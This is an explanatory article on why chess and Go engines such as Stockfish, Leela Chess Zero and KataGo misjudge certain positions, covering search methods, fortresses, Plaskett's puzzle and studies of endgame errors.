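# Blind spots in chess and Go engines that human experts found before automated adversarial search

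## How chess and Go engines judge a position

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses a move in a given position and gives a numerical estimate of how the game will end. The best engines now beat every human player, but they still misjudge some positions that a club player reads correctly. Players, chess problem composers and engine developers had found many such positions by hand before 2022, when researchers began training programs to search for them.

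An engine uses two parts to score a position. The *evaluator* scores a single position without looking ahead. The *search* runs through possible moves, calls the evaluator on the positions it reaches and passes the scores back to the position on the board. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing and explains why an engine needs both. An evaluator on its own misses the effects of imminent captures and threats, while a search on its own would never finish, because chess has roughly 10^47 positions and Go on the full board about 10^170.

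Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, is the strongest chess engine of 2026 on the public evidence. It won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, played from January to April 2026, by 59 points to 41 against a newcomer called Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish's opponent in the previous six finals, also played that season. Wu (2020) introduced KataGo, the most relevant Go engine here, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) still counts it among the strongest open-source programs. KataGo's published ratings compare its own networks with one another, so they show its progress but not its strength relative to rival engines. Leela Zero, an older Go engine, was trained in a volunteer project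 that ran for several years.

### The rules that matter

Under chess's fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move. A player who is far ahead in material but cannot make progress therefore gets half a point, and the defender in a fortress plays for this draw.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, and if the opponent fills that last point, the whole group is removed from the board. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround, and the second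 player typically gets 7.5 points as compensation, so losing a large group usually decides the game.

### Three kinds of evaluator

The oldest way for an engine to judge a position is with a formula that people write by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the features in the 2016 version of Stockfish's formula: the value of the pieces (material), tables of good and bad squares for each piece, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and some smaller patterns. Each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. Material dominates that sum in chess. Plaat notes that developers tend to prefer a fast formula to an accurate one because speed lets the search go deeper.

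Such a formula includes only the features its developers chose. If none of them describes locked positions, an extra rook counts for nearly as much in a locked position as on an open board. Plaat points out that when developers fix the formula for one type of position, they may not know whether they have created a weakness in another.

In 2020 Stockfish 12 added a second kind of evaluator, a small neural network known as NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which was first used in shogi, or Japanese chess. The network takes basic facts about a position as input, and the developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. It can score a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, so Stockfish could keep its fast search. The team removed the hand-written formula in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the team trained the network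 on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Errors in the Leela network's evaluations can therefore pass into Stockfish as wrong training labels.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described by Silver and colleagues, introduced the third kind. It has one large network with two outputs, called heads. The *policy head* gives each legal move a probability, which is an estimate of how much attention the move deserves. The *value head* gives one number for the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In chess, the network's inputs include the running count for the fifty-move rule. Leela Chess Zero, Leela Zero and KataGo all use this two-headed design. Wu gave KataGo further outputs that predict the final margin and the eventual owner of each point on the board. He reasoned that a win or loss alone doesn't show which region the network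 misjudged, while a map of ownership does.

Most of these Go networks are convolutional, meaning each layer computes a new value for a point from the points close to it. Silver and colleagues thought this suited Go well because the rules define liberties through adjacent points. But information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers, and some judgments depend on distant stones, such as how many liberties a group has when it winds across half the board, or how a ladder (a forced chase) will end on the far side. Wu added layers that pool information from the whole board to address this kind of problem. In July 2026 KataGo released its first official version with transformer networks, in which each point can use information from every other point within a single layer. Its self-play began to switch to them in late August.

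### Two kinds of search

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero is about 1000 points weaker on the Elo rating scale when it plays straight from its policy, without search. With a gap that large, the weaker side can expect to score about 0.3% of the points available in their games.

Stockfish uses *alpha-beta* search, an efficient form of an older procedure called minimax. Minimax assumes that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest, so the score of the current position is the best that the player to move can force. Alpha-beta reaches the same answer with less work. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative already examined, it skips the remaining replies to that move. In the best case, it examines about the square root of the number of final positions, or roughly a thousand out of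 a million.

Stockfish prunes far more than this, and the extra pruning carries risk. It discards or shortens lines that look poor, then returns to them at greater depths. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 at a depth of 50 half-moves considers on average only about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves that are usually legal at each half-move, so it can miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found sooner. A reported depth of 50 therefore does not guarantee that Stockfish has found everything within 50 half-moves.

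AlphaZero-type engines use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds its tree one position at a time. Each *visit* starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it arrives at a position not yet in the tree. The network scores the new position, and the search adds that score to the averages of all the positions along the path. When the visits run out, the engine normally plays the move that received most of them. (Some sources say playouts or simulations instead of visits.)

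What counts as promising depends on both heads. In KataGo, as Wu described it, the search picks the move with the highest

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the average value found behind the move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of visits it has had, and N is the number that all moves from that position have had together. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as a move collects visits. A move that the policy rates very low gets almost no bonus. Wu also starts an untried move up to 0.2 below the average value of its position. With these constants, a move that has a probability of one in a thousand must wait for more than 30,000 visits to its position before the search tries it once, provided that the moves already explored hold their value. In its training games AlphaZero used 800 visits per move.

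The two searches differ enormously in volume. In the 2017 matches AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

### How one wrong score reaches the top

Plaat uses a tree small enough to work out by hand. The player to move has three moves, here called A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluator scores the nine resulting positions from the first player's side, so the opponent will always choose the reply with the lowest score. One score is different in the last two columns.

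| Move | Correct scores after the three replies | Worth of the move | Scores with one error | Apparent worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 9, 6, 5 | 5 |

With correct scores, the best move is B, and the position is worth 2. Suppose the evaluator gives 9 to the position after the first reply to C, where the correct score is 1. The lowest score in C's row becomes 5, so the engine plays C and reports a score of 5. The opponent then plays the first reply, which leaves the first player with 1. One wrong score out of nine has changed both the engine's move and its score for the position. An overestimate does harm when it makes the engine miss the reply that refutes a move. The same mistake after the first reply to A, a 9 in place of the 6, would have done no harm, because the opponent has better replies to A anyway.

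Monte Carlo search has the same problem with this tree. On the opponent's turn, it favors the replies that look good for the opponent, which are now the ones scored 5 and 6. The reply scored 9 looks like a blunder and gets few visits, so most of the extra search goes to the other replies instead of the misjudged one. In either kind of search, looking further ahead can correct the score if the evaluator is right about the positions that follow that reply. If it misjudges those positions and later ones too, the score of 9 can remain at any depth the engine will reach.

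Silver and colleagues argued that Monte Carlo search is safer than minimax to combine with a neural network, because it averages many scores and their errors tend to cancel, while minimax passes the largest error up to the root of the search tree. They offered this as a likely explanation but did not test it separately. Plaat also says that minimax tends to amplify noise in the scores, but adds that deeper search seldom gives worse results in practice. Stockfish's record since 2020, using a network inside an alpha-beta search, suggests that the problem was manageable. Averaging also helps only when some scores are too high and others too low. If an evaluator overrates every position of a certain type, the average will also be too high.

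### Where the training positions come from

AlphaZero learned without human games. Its network started with random settings and played against itself, using the search to choose moves for both sides. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the value head so that its predictions for that game's positions were closer to the actual result, and adjusted the policy head towards the moves the search had visited most. The improved network then played the next games. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go. KataGo's public training run, for which volunteers' computers have supplied games since November 2020, had passed 106 million games by the autumn of 2026.

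Self-play training corrects the network only on positions that come up. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that AlphaZero begins every training game from the initial position and often reaches the end of a game before it has explored positions deeper in the tree. Random noise in the choice of moves adds some variety, but both players use the same network and so tend to favor the same moves. If the policy never suggests a certain plan for either side, the plan rarely appears on the board, and no loss reveals any error in how the network evaluates it. KataGo widens the range somewhat by starting some games after a few random moves drawn from its policy, or from altered positions taken from earlier games.

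Forty-four million training games cover a tiny fraction of the 10^47 possible chess positions, so an engine meets new positions in almost every game. It handles most of them very well because they resemble positions it has seen. Its judgment is more doubtful when a position combines features in a way that self-play seldom or never produced. Zahavy and colleagues give this as one reason chess puzzles can be hard for engines, along with counterintuitive moves and the need for long plans.

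### What the number claims

Chess engines traditionally report scores in pawns, so +1.00 once meant an advantage worth about one pawn. Stockfish has since calibrated its scale to results. A score of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 means equal chances for both sides, with a draw almost certain. These probabilities apply to games between two copies of Stockfish at a particular time limit, and the developers drew the published curves from games of version 15.1, released in December 2022. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces a later fit to about two million games, which put the share of draws at 0.00 at about 98%. Scores from older engines were not calibrated to results in this way, so a score of +5 from 2015 is not equivalent to the same score from 2026.

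AlphaZero's value is an expected result. In chess, a value of zero fits both a dead draw and a wild position that each side will win half the time. Since July 2019, Leela Chess Zero's networks have distinguished these cases by predicting the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately (*Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, 2020). Go has no draws when the compensation includes a half point, so a single win probability is enough.

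With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. An engine's evaluation is a forecast of the result. A forecast of +0.30 is reasonable in a drawn position, since most games from there would end in a draw, but +6.00 in a position that neither side can win is an error because it predicts an almost certain win.

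## What counts as a blind spot, and when it is a missing concept

When an engine scores a drawn position at +6.00, a slightly longer search may correct the error, or the error may persist through any search that is practical to run. Players tend to call either error a blind spot, but only a persistent error suggests that the engine lacks some piece of knowledge.

### Definitions

A *blind spot* is a position, or a family of positions, whose true value is known and which a strong engine misjudges at a stated search budget. The engine may score the position wrongly or choose a move that throws away a win or a draw. The definition must include the budget because an error at one visit per move may disappear at a hundred.

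A *horizon effect* is an error that occurs because the decisive event lies beyond the depth searched, and it disappears when the search reaches that event. Suppose a capture on the twelfth half-move decides the game, but the engine searches only ten half-moves ahead. The evaluator then scores positions in which the capture has not happened yet. Searching two half-moves deeper corrects the error.

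A blind spot is a *concept gap* if it covers a whole family of positions and the engine lacks one simple rule that would settle them all. One such rule is "Extra pieces are worth nothing if they can never get through." A club player can learn it in a minute, and it settles the Penrose position, a fully blocked chess position from 2017 that is drawn although Black is far ahead in material.

It is harder to show that an engine lacks a rule than that it made a mistake, because nobody can simply look up a rule in a network's weights. The evidence has to come from how the engine's evaluation changes when someone alters the position or the amount of search.

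### Four checks

The true value must come from a source independent of the engine under test. Zahavy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Stockfish and a related engine, Crystal, on several sets of chess puzzles. The engines did best on two sets whose solutions had been verified with Stockfish, which the researchers did not find surprising. An engine is unlikely to fail a test if it was used to verify the answers. When no independent value is available, a weaker method can still expose errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares the scores that Leela Chess Zero gives to positions whose values are logically related. If two scores that should agree are far apart, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

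The error should also persist when the engine searches more, though this is a matter of degree. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo by capturing groups of stones that form a closed loop. The program won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. KataGo therefore still lost most games with about 2,400 times as much search.

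An engine can misjudge a single position for some incidental reason, so the third check is whether the error recurs when someone shifts the pieces, changes their number or recreates the same idea elsewhere on the board. If the engine is missing a rule, it should make the error across the positions that the rule covers.

The last check uses a twin, a position with one small change that changes the true value. For example, opening a single file in a blocked chess position can let the extra rooks get in and win. An engine that scores both versions at +6.00 is right about the open one, but its score evidently doesn't depend on the open file. Wang and colleagues used the reverse of this test on KataGo's evaluator. They changed the colour of one or two stones to break a loop without changing the best move or which side was ahead. Many versions of the network gave the two boards dramatically different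 scores, so their evaluations depended on a feature that made no difference to the game.

A horizon effect is the simplest explanation for an error that more search quickly removes. If the error persists despite more search, recurs across the family and extends to the twin, a missing rule becomes a serious candidate, although a later section considers whether even that evidence is enough.

### Where true values come from

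For chess positions with few pieces, the result with perfect play can be looked up in an *endgame tablebase*. Programs build tablebases by working backwards from checkmates to the earlier positions that lead to them by force. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including both kings. Each entry gives the result and the moves that preserve it, and some tablebases also give the number of half-moves to mate.

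Go has no equivalent for the full board, but exact solvers exist for special cases. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses one for late endgames in which secure stones have divided the unsettled parts of the board into separate areas. The solver searches each area on its own and works out how much a move there gains, which is called the move's *incentive*. If one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, the solver plays that move without further search. Incentives can't always be ranked, and when they can't, the solver runs a minimax search over the remaining candidates. It can solve problems with solutions longer than 60 moves.

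Another kind of solver deals with life-and-death problems, in which one player must save a group of stones and the other must capture it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that works out which part of the board matters to the result and skips the attacker's moves outside it. A line ends when the group is unconditionally alive, meaning the attacker couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row.

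Some positions are too large for any of these methods but have a structure that allows a short proof by hand. An expert's answer without a proof is less secure. Shih and colleagues examined seven problems from the *Life and Death Dictionary* by the Go grandmaster Cho Chikun, and their solvers' answers differed from the book's on two of them. In one case, the book had considered the solvers' move and rejected it because it saves less territory, so the disagreement was about what counts as a solution. In the other, the book gives a single correct first move, and the solvers found another.

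### How often engines miss exact answers

Where exact answers exist, we can count an engine's mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this for Leela Chess Zero in endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so winning slowly was not a mistake. They compared a strong network with one that had received only 60 updates from random play.

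Their counts for the six four-piece endgames cover about 20.6 million positions. Across all six, the weak network had an error rate of 10% when it played straight from its policy, and the strong network 0.23%. With 400 visits per move, the rates fell to 0.83% and 0.0035%. The strong network with search made 714 mistakes in these endgames, or about one in every 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endgames.

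The remaining mistakes look mostly like horizon effects. In the endgame of queen against rook, searching 400 visits removed every error in positions where the decisive mate was close, but left some where it was far away. In one position that Haque and colleagues followed, two king moves win and a third only draws. Both the policy head and the value head rated the drawing move above the winning ones, and the search kept selecting it until about 12,000 visits. In another, the policy head narrowly favored the winning pawn move, but the search selected a drawing king move until between 2,200 and 2,700 visits. So a small search can replace a good first guess with a mistake that a larger search corrects. In all the cases they analysed, deeper search eventually found the right move.

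Sadmine, Husna and Müller's *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and some five-piece endgames. Using only their networks, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. The team set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, far below their full strength, so these rates may well overstate the errors of an unrestricted engine. In the four sets of positions where the team added a search of up to 400 nodes, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

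The paper's results for king, queen and rook against king and pawn show a weakness in Stockfish, but not a missing concept. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish got wrong, and a human player would usually just take it. However, Stockfish got only 2,388 of the endgame's roughly 930,000 winning positions wrong. By the paper's figures, its error rate was about 0.4% when the pawn was under attack and about 0.08% when it was safe. If Stockfish lacked the rule "take the pawn", it would have made far more mistakes when the pawn was under attack. The pattern also doesn't extend to most similar endgames. In six of the other seven with a lone black pawn, the pawn was under attack less often in the positions Stockfish got wrong than in those it got right.

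KataGo did less well against the exact Go solver. Husna and Müller started from 22 endgame problems in Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They added versions with clearly separated areas, positions from perfect games that began with nine of these, and a large set of simplified endgames drawn from one problem. The percentages give the share of positions in which KataGo's strong network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

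| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with separated areas | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified endgames | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two rows are higher partly because many of those positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions.

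More search did not reliably help. As the search grew from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. One original problem has a single winning move, and KataGo missed it in a search of more than 200,000 visits. It gave White less than a 40% chance of winning after every candidate, and from about 25,600 visits onwards it devoted nearly all its search to a losing move. In another problem, a small search chose a winning move, but a longer search switched to a different move.

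Those two problems are blind spots by any definition, since the true value is exact and the error persists after a great deal of search. Whether they also show a missing concept depends on how simple a rule must be to count as a concept. Husna and Müller report that KataGo struggled most in endgames with long corridors of similar value, where it often preferred an easy capture worth slightly less than the best move. A precise theory identifies the best move in such positions, but it takes a book to explain, and a club player would hardly apply it during a game.

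Their data also show the risk of inferring too much from correct answers, because KataGo could win without ranking the moves correctly. In 345 of the simplified endgames, the theory picks out a best incentive. With 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in all of them but a move with the best incentive in only 74%.

Shih and colleagues describe a case where the evaluator was badly wrong but the engine as a whole was not. Their better solver proved 83 of 106 problems from Cho's book within five minutes each, guided by a small network that they had trained on life-and-death problems. Three of the seven problems they studied closely involve sacrificing several stones and then playing in the vacated space to capture the opponent's stones (Go players call this *ishinoshita*, "under the stones"). In one of the three, the network gave White a value of 0.99 in a position that Black wins. In another,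 it gave Black 0.99 where White wins, and the search gradually brought that down to −0.95. They suspect that such patterns were too rare in training. They give no overall error rate for the network, and it is far smaller than KataGo's, so these values are weak evidence about top engines. But the second example shows that search can make up for knowledge the evaluator lacks, so an error that disappears with more visits may still have begun as a gap in the evaluator.

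### Plaskett's puzzle

Some positions defeat engines without involving any simple idea. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen devised the best-known example around 1970, and it became famous when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. According to the usual account, only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material and starts with two knight checks, then gives a bishop check that lets Black capture the knight. White then promotes a pawn to a queen, lets Black capture the queen too, and finally checkmates with the bishop.

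The composer's solution contained a mistake. On the fourth move, Black can move the king aside and avoid the planned mate, although White still wins. The puzzle works if one black knight starts on the corner square h8 instead.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tried both versions on Stockfish 14. At a reported depth of 30, Stockfish evaluated White as 2.84 pawns behind in the original, and the winning move was not among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes on an ordinary processor, it evaluated White as 3.99 pawns ahead in the same position. In the corrected version, it found a forced mate at depth 37, after about 24 minutes and 1.9 billion positions, although the mate is only 30 half-moves long. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to Stockfish searching unpromising moves less deeply, which would affect the bishop check because it leaves a knight hanging. The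 search along that line was shallower than the reported depth suggests.

Faster hardware reduces the search time. MikeB (2020), in *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, ran a program derived from Stockfish on the original version, and it found the first move in 24 seconds, after searching 2.4 billion positions. These tests are more than five years old, and current engines may need less time.

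Leela Chess Zero did not solve the corrected puzzle in 60 million visits. Its policy gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4%, about half that of a plausible knight capture, and the search spent 92.5% of its visits on the capture. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million visits. In the failed attempt, that move had received about 7.4% of the visits, or 4.4 million. If the same proportions had held, a search perhaps a quarter longer might have been enough.

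The puzzle is a blind spot at ordinary budgets but not at larger ones, at least for Stockfish. No rule a club player could state would solve it, and strong grandmasters failed at it too. Positions that require long calculation are also fairly easy to produce. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes computer-generated examples that often take Stockfish a long time, probably because the many pieces on the board make the search tree large.

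### A Go board with a simple winning rule

The opposite case is a Go board that Wang and colleagues built by hand and published in an appendix. A large white group sits on the right, and Black has several separate columns of stones with gaps between them. It is Black's turn, and Black can always win by following one rule. If White plays in the gap between two black groups, Black answers at the other point of that gap and connects them. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two groups that are still apart. Eventually all the black groups are connected, and Black captures the white group because it cannot escape.

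A beginner could follow the rule, and it amounts to a proof, so the position's true value is certain. Yet when KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost as Black in 40% of the games. This failure looks like a plain case of a missing concept.

Wang and colleagues suggest a different explanation. Black's strategy is simple, but Black has to carry it out without error over a long stretch of play, because one missed reply lets White cut through. Even a small chance of error at each reply would then add up. For illustration, if Black had to answer White correctly 20 times and failed 2.5% of the time, independently at each reply, it would get through all 20 with probability 0.975^20, or about 60%, and lose about 40% of the games. An engine that gives the right reply 97.5% of the time is hardly ignorant of the rule in any ordinary sense.

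The figure of 20 is invented, though, and the result depends heavily on it. White was also KataGo, and if KataGo lacks the concept of why the gaps matter, it may seldom attack them. If White tested Black only twice in a typical game, Black would have to fail 22.5% of the time to lose 40% of the games, which would be a much more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues don't report how many visits KataGo used or which moves lost the games, so we can't tell from the 40% which of the two explanations is right.

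Further experiments could help show whether KataGo lacks the rule or knows it and occasionally slips. The simplest would vary the number of gaps and have a scripted White attack every one. If Black has an independent 2.5% chance of slipping on each reply, it should win about 78% of games that require 10 replies and about 36% of games that require 40. If KataGo lacks the rule, it should already do poorly with two or three gaps, at least with too few visits to calculate the consequences of each cut. Repeating the games with more visits would also help, since occasional slips ought to become rare when the engine has time to examine White's next move.

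KataGo's score for the starting position would be limited evidence of a missing rule. Its value head learns to predict the results of KataGo's own games, so a 60% chance for Black might be an accurate forecast for a player that sometimes slips. Comparing that score with the score for a nearly identical position would give better evidence. Suppose White already holds both points of one gap in the second position, so Black can no longer close the ring and the white group should escape. An evaluator that takes the connections into account should give Black a much lower chance there. If KataGo gives both positions nearly the same score, the case for a missing rule becomes much stronger.

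## Fortresses: material that cannot be used

In chess, the side with more material usually wins by trading pieces and promoting a pawn to a queen. That plan fails against a *fortress*, a position where the defender has less material, sometimes a queen less, but the attacker cannot break through. With correct play, the game is a draw.

In one small example, White has a king, a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on the a-file, and Black has only a king, in the corner on a8. The pawn can promote only on a8, which the bishop can never attack because it is a light square. Black moves the king back and forth between the corner and a neighbouring square. If White covers all the neighbouring squares, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate. An engine that consults a tablebase will get an ending this small right, but engines have trouble with fortresses that have too many pieces for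 a tablebase.

### What a fortress requires

Is there an exact definition? The Icelandic grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in *Formal definition of fortresses*, a forum thread from November 2021, put that question to chess programmers. He started from four informal conditions that go back to the endgame author Jesús de la Villa:

- The stronger side has no useful pawn breakthrough.
- If it has pawns, they are firmly blocked.
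- Its king can't get in, because it is cut off or stuck near the edge of the board.
- The defender always has a spare waiting move.

The last condition matters because chess players are not allowed to pass. A defender who runs out of harmless moves has to give something up, a situation known as *zugzwang*.

The programmer H. G. Muller replied with the definition he uses for endgame tables, which counts a position as a fortress draw if the defender can draw without perpetual check or a forced gain of material. This definition is exact, but it only helps someone who has the table and so already knows the result.

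For larger positions, analysts usually prove a fortress by hand using a closed set. They describe a set of positions, for example "the pawns stand like this and the black king is on one of these four squares", and show that after any move by the attacker, the defender has a reply that leads back into the set. If no position in the set is lost at once, the defender can hold out forever, or until the fifty-move rule ends the game.

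The word "useful" makes de la Villa's list hard to apply. A blocked pawn is easy to see, but working out whether a pawn sacrifice would open the position may take a long calculation. Fortresses in general are therefore not a concept gap in the strict sense, because no single simple rule settles every case. Some subfamilies do have such a rule. If a wall of locked pawns crosses the whole board and no piece sacrifice would profitably break it, a club player can recognize the fortress at a glance. The Penrose position belongs to this group.

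### Why the score stays high

In a post on the weaknesses of early engines, Leela Chess Zero (2018) singled out fortresses as the worst. Engines misjudged them because the classical evaluator emphasized material. In a fortress, the attacker's extra pieces stay on the board in nearly every line the search examines, so nearly every position at the end of a line gets about the same high score.

Two rules could in principle correct an engine's misjudgment of a fortress. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but an attacker with a queen can easily avoid repeating. For example, if the white queen can reach 20 squares, the white king 10 and the black king 3, there are 600 arrangements of those three pieces, far more than White needs for 50 moves. Under the fifty-move rule, the draw is 100 half-moves away, and an attacker with a spare pawn move can postpone it further. The error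 is therefore a kind of horizon effect that no practical search removes.

A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong move. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* recalls a 1979 game in which the program CHESS 4.8 had a pawn one step from promotion against the queen of the international master David Levy. The program scored the position as lost, yet it defended perfectly and drew. An engine can hold a draw that its evaluator scores as lost when every alternative scores even worse.

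The error is more serious when the defender has to build the fortress first. The same article gives a 1912 study by W. E. Rudolph in which White, already far behind in material, must give up more. White sacrifices a bishop with check on a4 and then advances one pawn after another, most with check, until a chain runs diagonally from b3 to f5 by way of e6. Black ends up two rooks and a bishop ahead but can't get past the pawns. According to ChessBase, engines playing White choose a different first move and lose, although the article doesn't name the engine versions.

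An engine that evaluates positions by counting material can throw away the draw even after the wall is complete. Black's only winning attempt is to put a rook where a white pawn can take it, since the capture would open the wall. White draws by declining every such offer, but a material count strongly favors taking the rook.

### The queen White should not have taken

In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, tried to use this weakness to find fortresses. The paper begins with a position from the endgame manual by the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky, taken from a game that Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai played in Schilde, Belgium, in 1970.

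Hazai, playing Black, had a difficult ending and moved his queen to b6, where a white knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and so did every leading engine that Guid and Bratko considered. Black recaptured with a pawn and now threatened to lock the kingside by advancing the h-pawn. White tried to open the position first by offering a pawn on h4. Black took it, and White moved the queen to d2, aiming at the kingside. Black then pushed the front h-pawn to h3, where White had to capture it, and moved the other h-pawn to h4. That closed the last entrance, so White could not make progress with a queen against a bishop, and the players soon agreed to a draw.

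White could win by leaving the black queen alone. In Dvoretsky's plan, the white queen goes to d2, the king walks to a4, and the knight goes through b2, d3 and c1 to b3. There it attacks the pawn on a5, which Black can't hold. The plan takes many quiet moves to win only a pawn, while the capture immediately wins a queen for a knight. An evaluator that counts material will rate the capture higher unless the search finds that it leads to something bad for White. In a fortress the search finds nothing like that, because White keeps the advantage but can never turn it into a win.

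The capture works if White prepares it by first moving the queen to c1 and Black makes an indifferent reply. White can then take the queen and play the pawn to h4 as before. When Black accepts the pawn, the white queen goes to h1 and on to h3 before Black can seal the kingside, and White wins. The two versions have the same material after the exchange of queen for knight, so a score based on material would be about right in one and badly wrong in the other. That makes them natural twins, although Guid and Bratko did not run an engine on the prepared version.

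A strong human player made the same mistake as the engines. Hazai's trap worked because taking a queen is nearly always right. Human players can easily see the fortress once it is on the board, but foreseeing it four moves earlier is a different task.

### Scores that stop moving

In a won position, an engine's score normally rises as it searches more deeply, because it finds more captures and promotions. In a fortress, deeper search finds no further progress, so Guid and Bratko proposed looking for high scores that stop changing beyond a certain depth. A second sign is that several moves get the same score, since it makes no difference how the attacker shuffles the pieces.

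Rybka, one of the top engines of the time, scored the finished Petrosian–Hazai fortress between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves, a range of 0.06 of a pawn. (The paper prints the scores with a minus sign although White is ahead.) In a simpler fortress from Dvoretsky's book, Rybka's five best moves had practically equal scores from depth 9 on and identical scores at depth 20.

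Guid and Bratko then took twelve positions that Dvoretsky describes as fortresses and ran Rybka and Houdini 1.5a on each, again from depth 2 to depth 20. They don't give the Rybka version for these runs, but submitted the paper in December 2011. Both engines' scores levelled off in all twelve positions. Houdini's wavered slightly, but much less than one would expect in a position that is being won.

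These runs meet two of the conditions for a serious blind spot, since the error survives an increase in search and recurs across different positions. They are weaker as a test of the detection method. With only twelve positions, a method that misses one fortress in five would still catch them all about 7% of the time. More importantly, Guid and Bratko did not run a matching set of won positions, so the experiment does not show how often the method mistakes a won position for a fortress. They call for a statistically significant set of test cases.

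The method's usefulness could depend on that missing rate. Suppose 2% of positions with a large material lead are fortresses, and the test flags all of them but also 5% of the won positions. In 1,000 such positions, it would flag 20 fortresses and 49 wins, so only 29% of the flagged positions would be fortresses. These percentages are invented, but any test for something rare has this problem.

### Flat scores in won positions

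The paper contains two positions that the proposed test wrongly identifies as fortresses. One is a Dvoretsky position that White can win, although White appears to face an unbreakable barrier and Rybka's scores for its highest-ranked moves stay flat up to depth 20. White wins by advancing a pawn to g4, where Black can take it in two ways. If Black takes with the f-pawn, White pushes a pawn to f5, and if Black takes with the h-pawn, White pushes one to h5. White gives up two of three remaining pawns and breaks through.

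Under its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend g4 even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko set it to calculate an exact score for every legal move, g4 scored highest at depth 17. Pruning probably explains the difference, because under normal settings an engine spends little effort on a move that begins by losing a pawn. Pruning probably also delayed Stockfish on Plaskett's puzzle.

Guid and Bratko turn this into a second step of their procedure. When the scores level off, the user should have the engine examine all legal moves to a moderate depth and look for one whose score keeps rising, even if it is still lower than the others. The score of g4 rose steadily between depths 2 and 10, and a full examination to depth 12 took less than ten seconds on a 1.83 GHz computer. This step can therefore catch the false alarm in this case, provided that the breakthrough begins to raise the score within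 the depth that the engine can reach for every move.

The other example is the elementary ending of king and rook against king, which any club player can win. When Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated program of 2006, searched four or more half-moves without reaching a checkmate, it gave every winning position in this ending a score of exactly 4.92. Guid and Bratko had it play 100 games against a perfect defence from positions where mate was 16 moves away. Searching 10 half-moves, it failed to mate within the fifty-move limit in 19 of them. When it searched only 2 half-moves, it did not give all winning positions the same score, and it won every game in a separate trial from random positions. Later versions of Rybka did not have this fault.

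Here the score was flat because the evaluator did not measure progress. A flat score can therefore come from a fortress, a hidden breakthrough or an evaluator like this one, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A modern network that predicts the result can also give a flat score in an easy win, because its estimate may start near the maximum, a 100% chance of winning, and have almost no room to rise.

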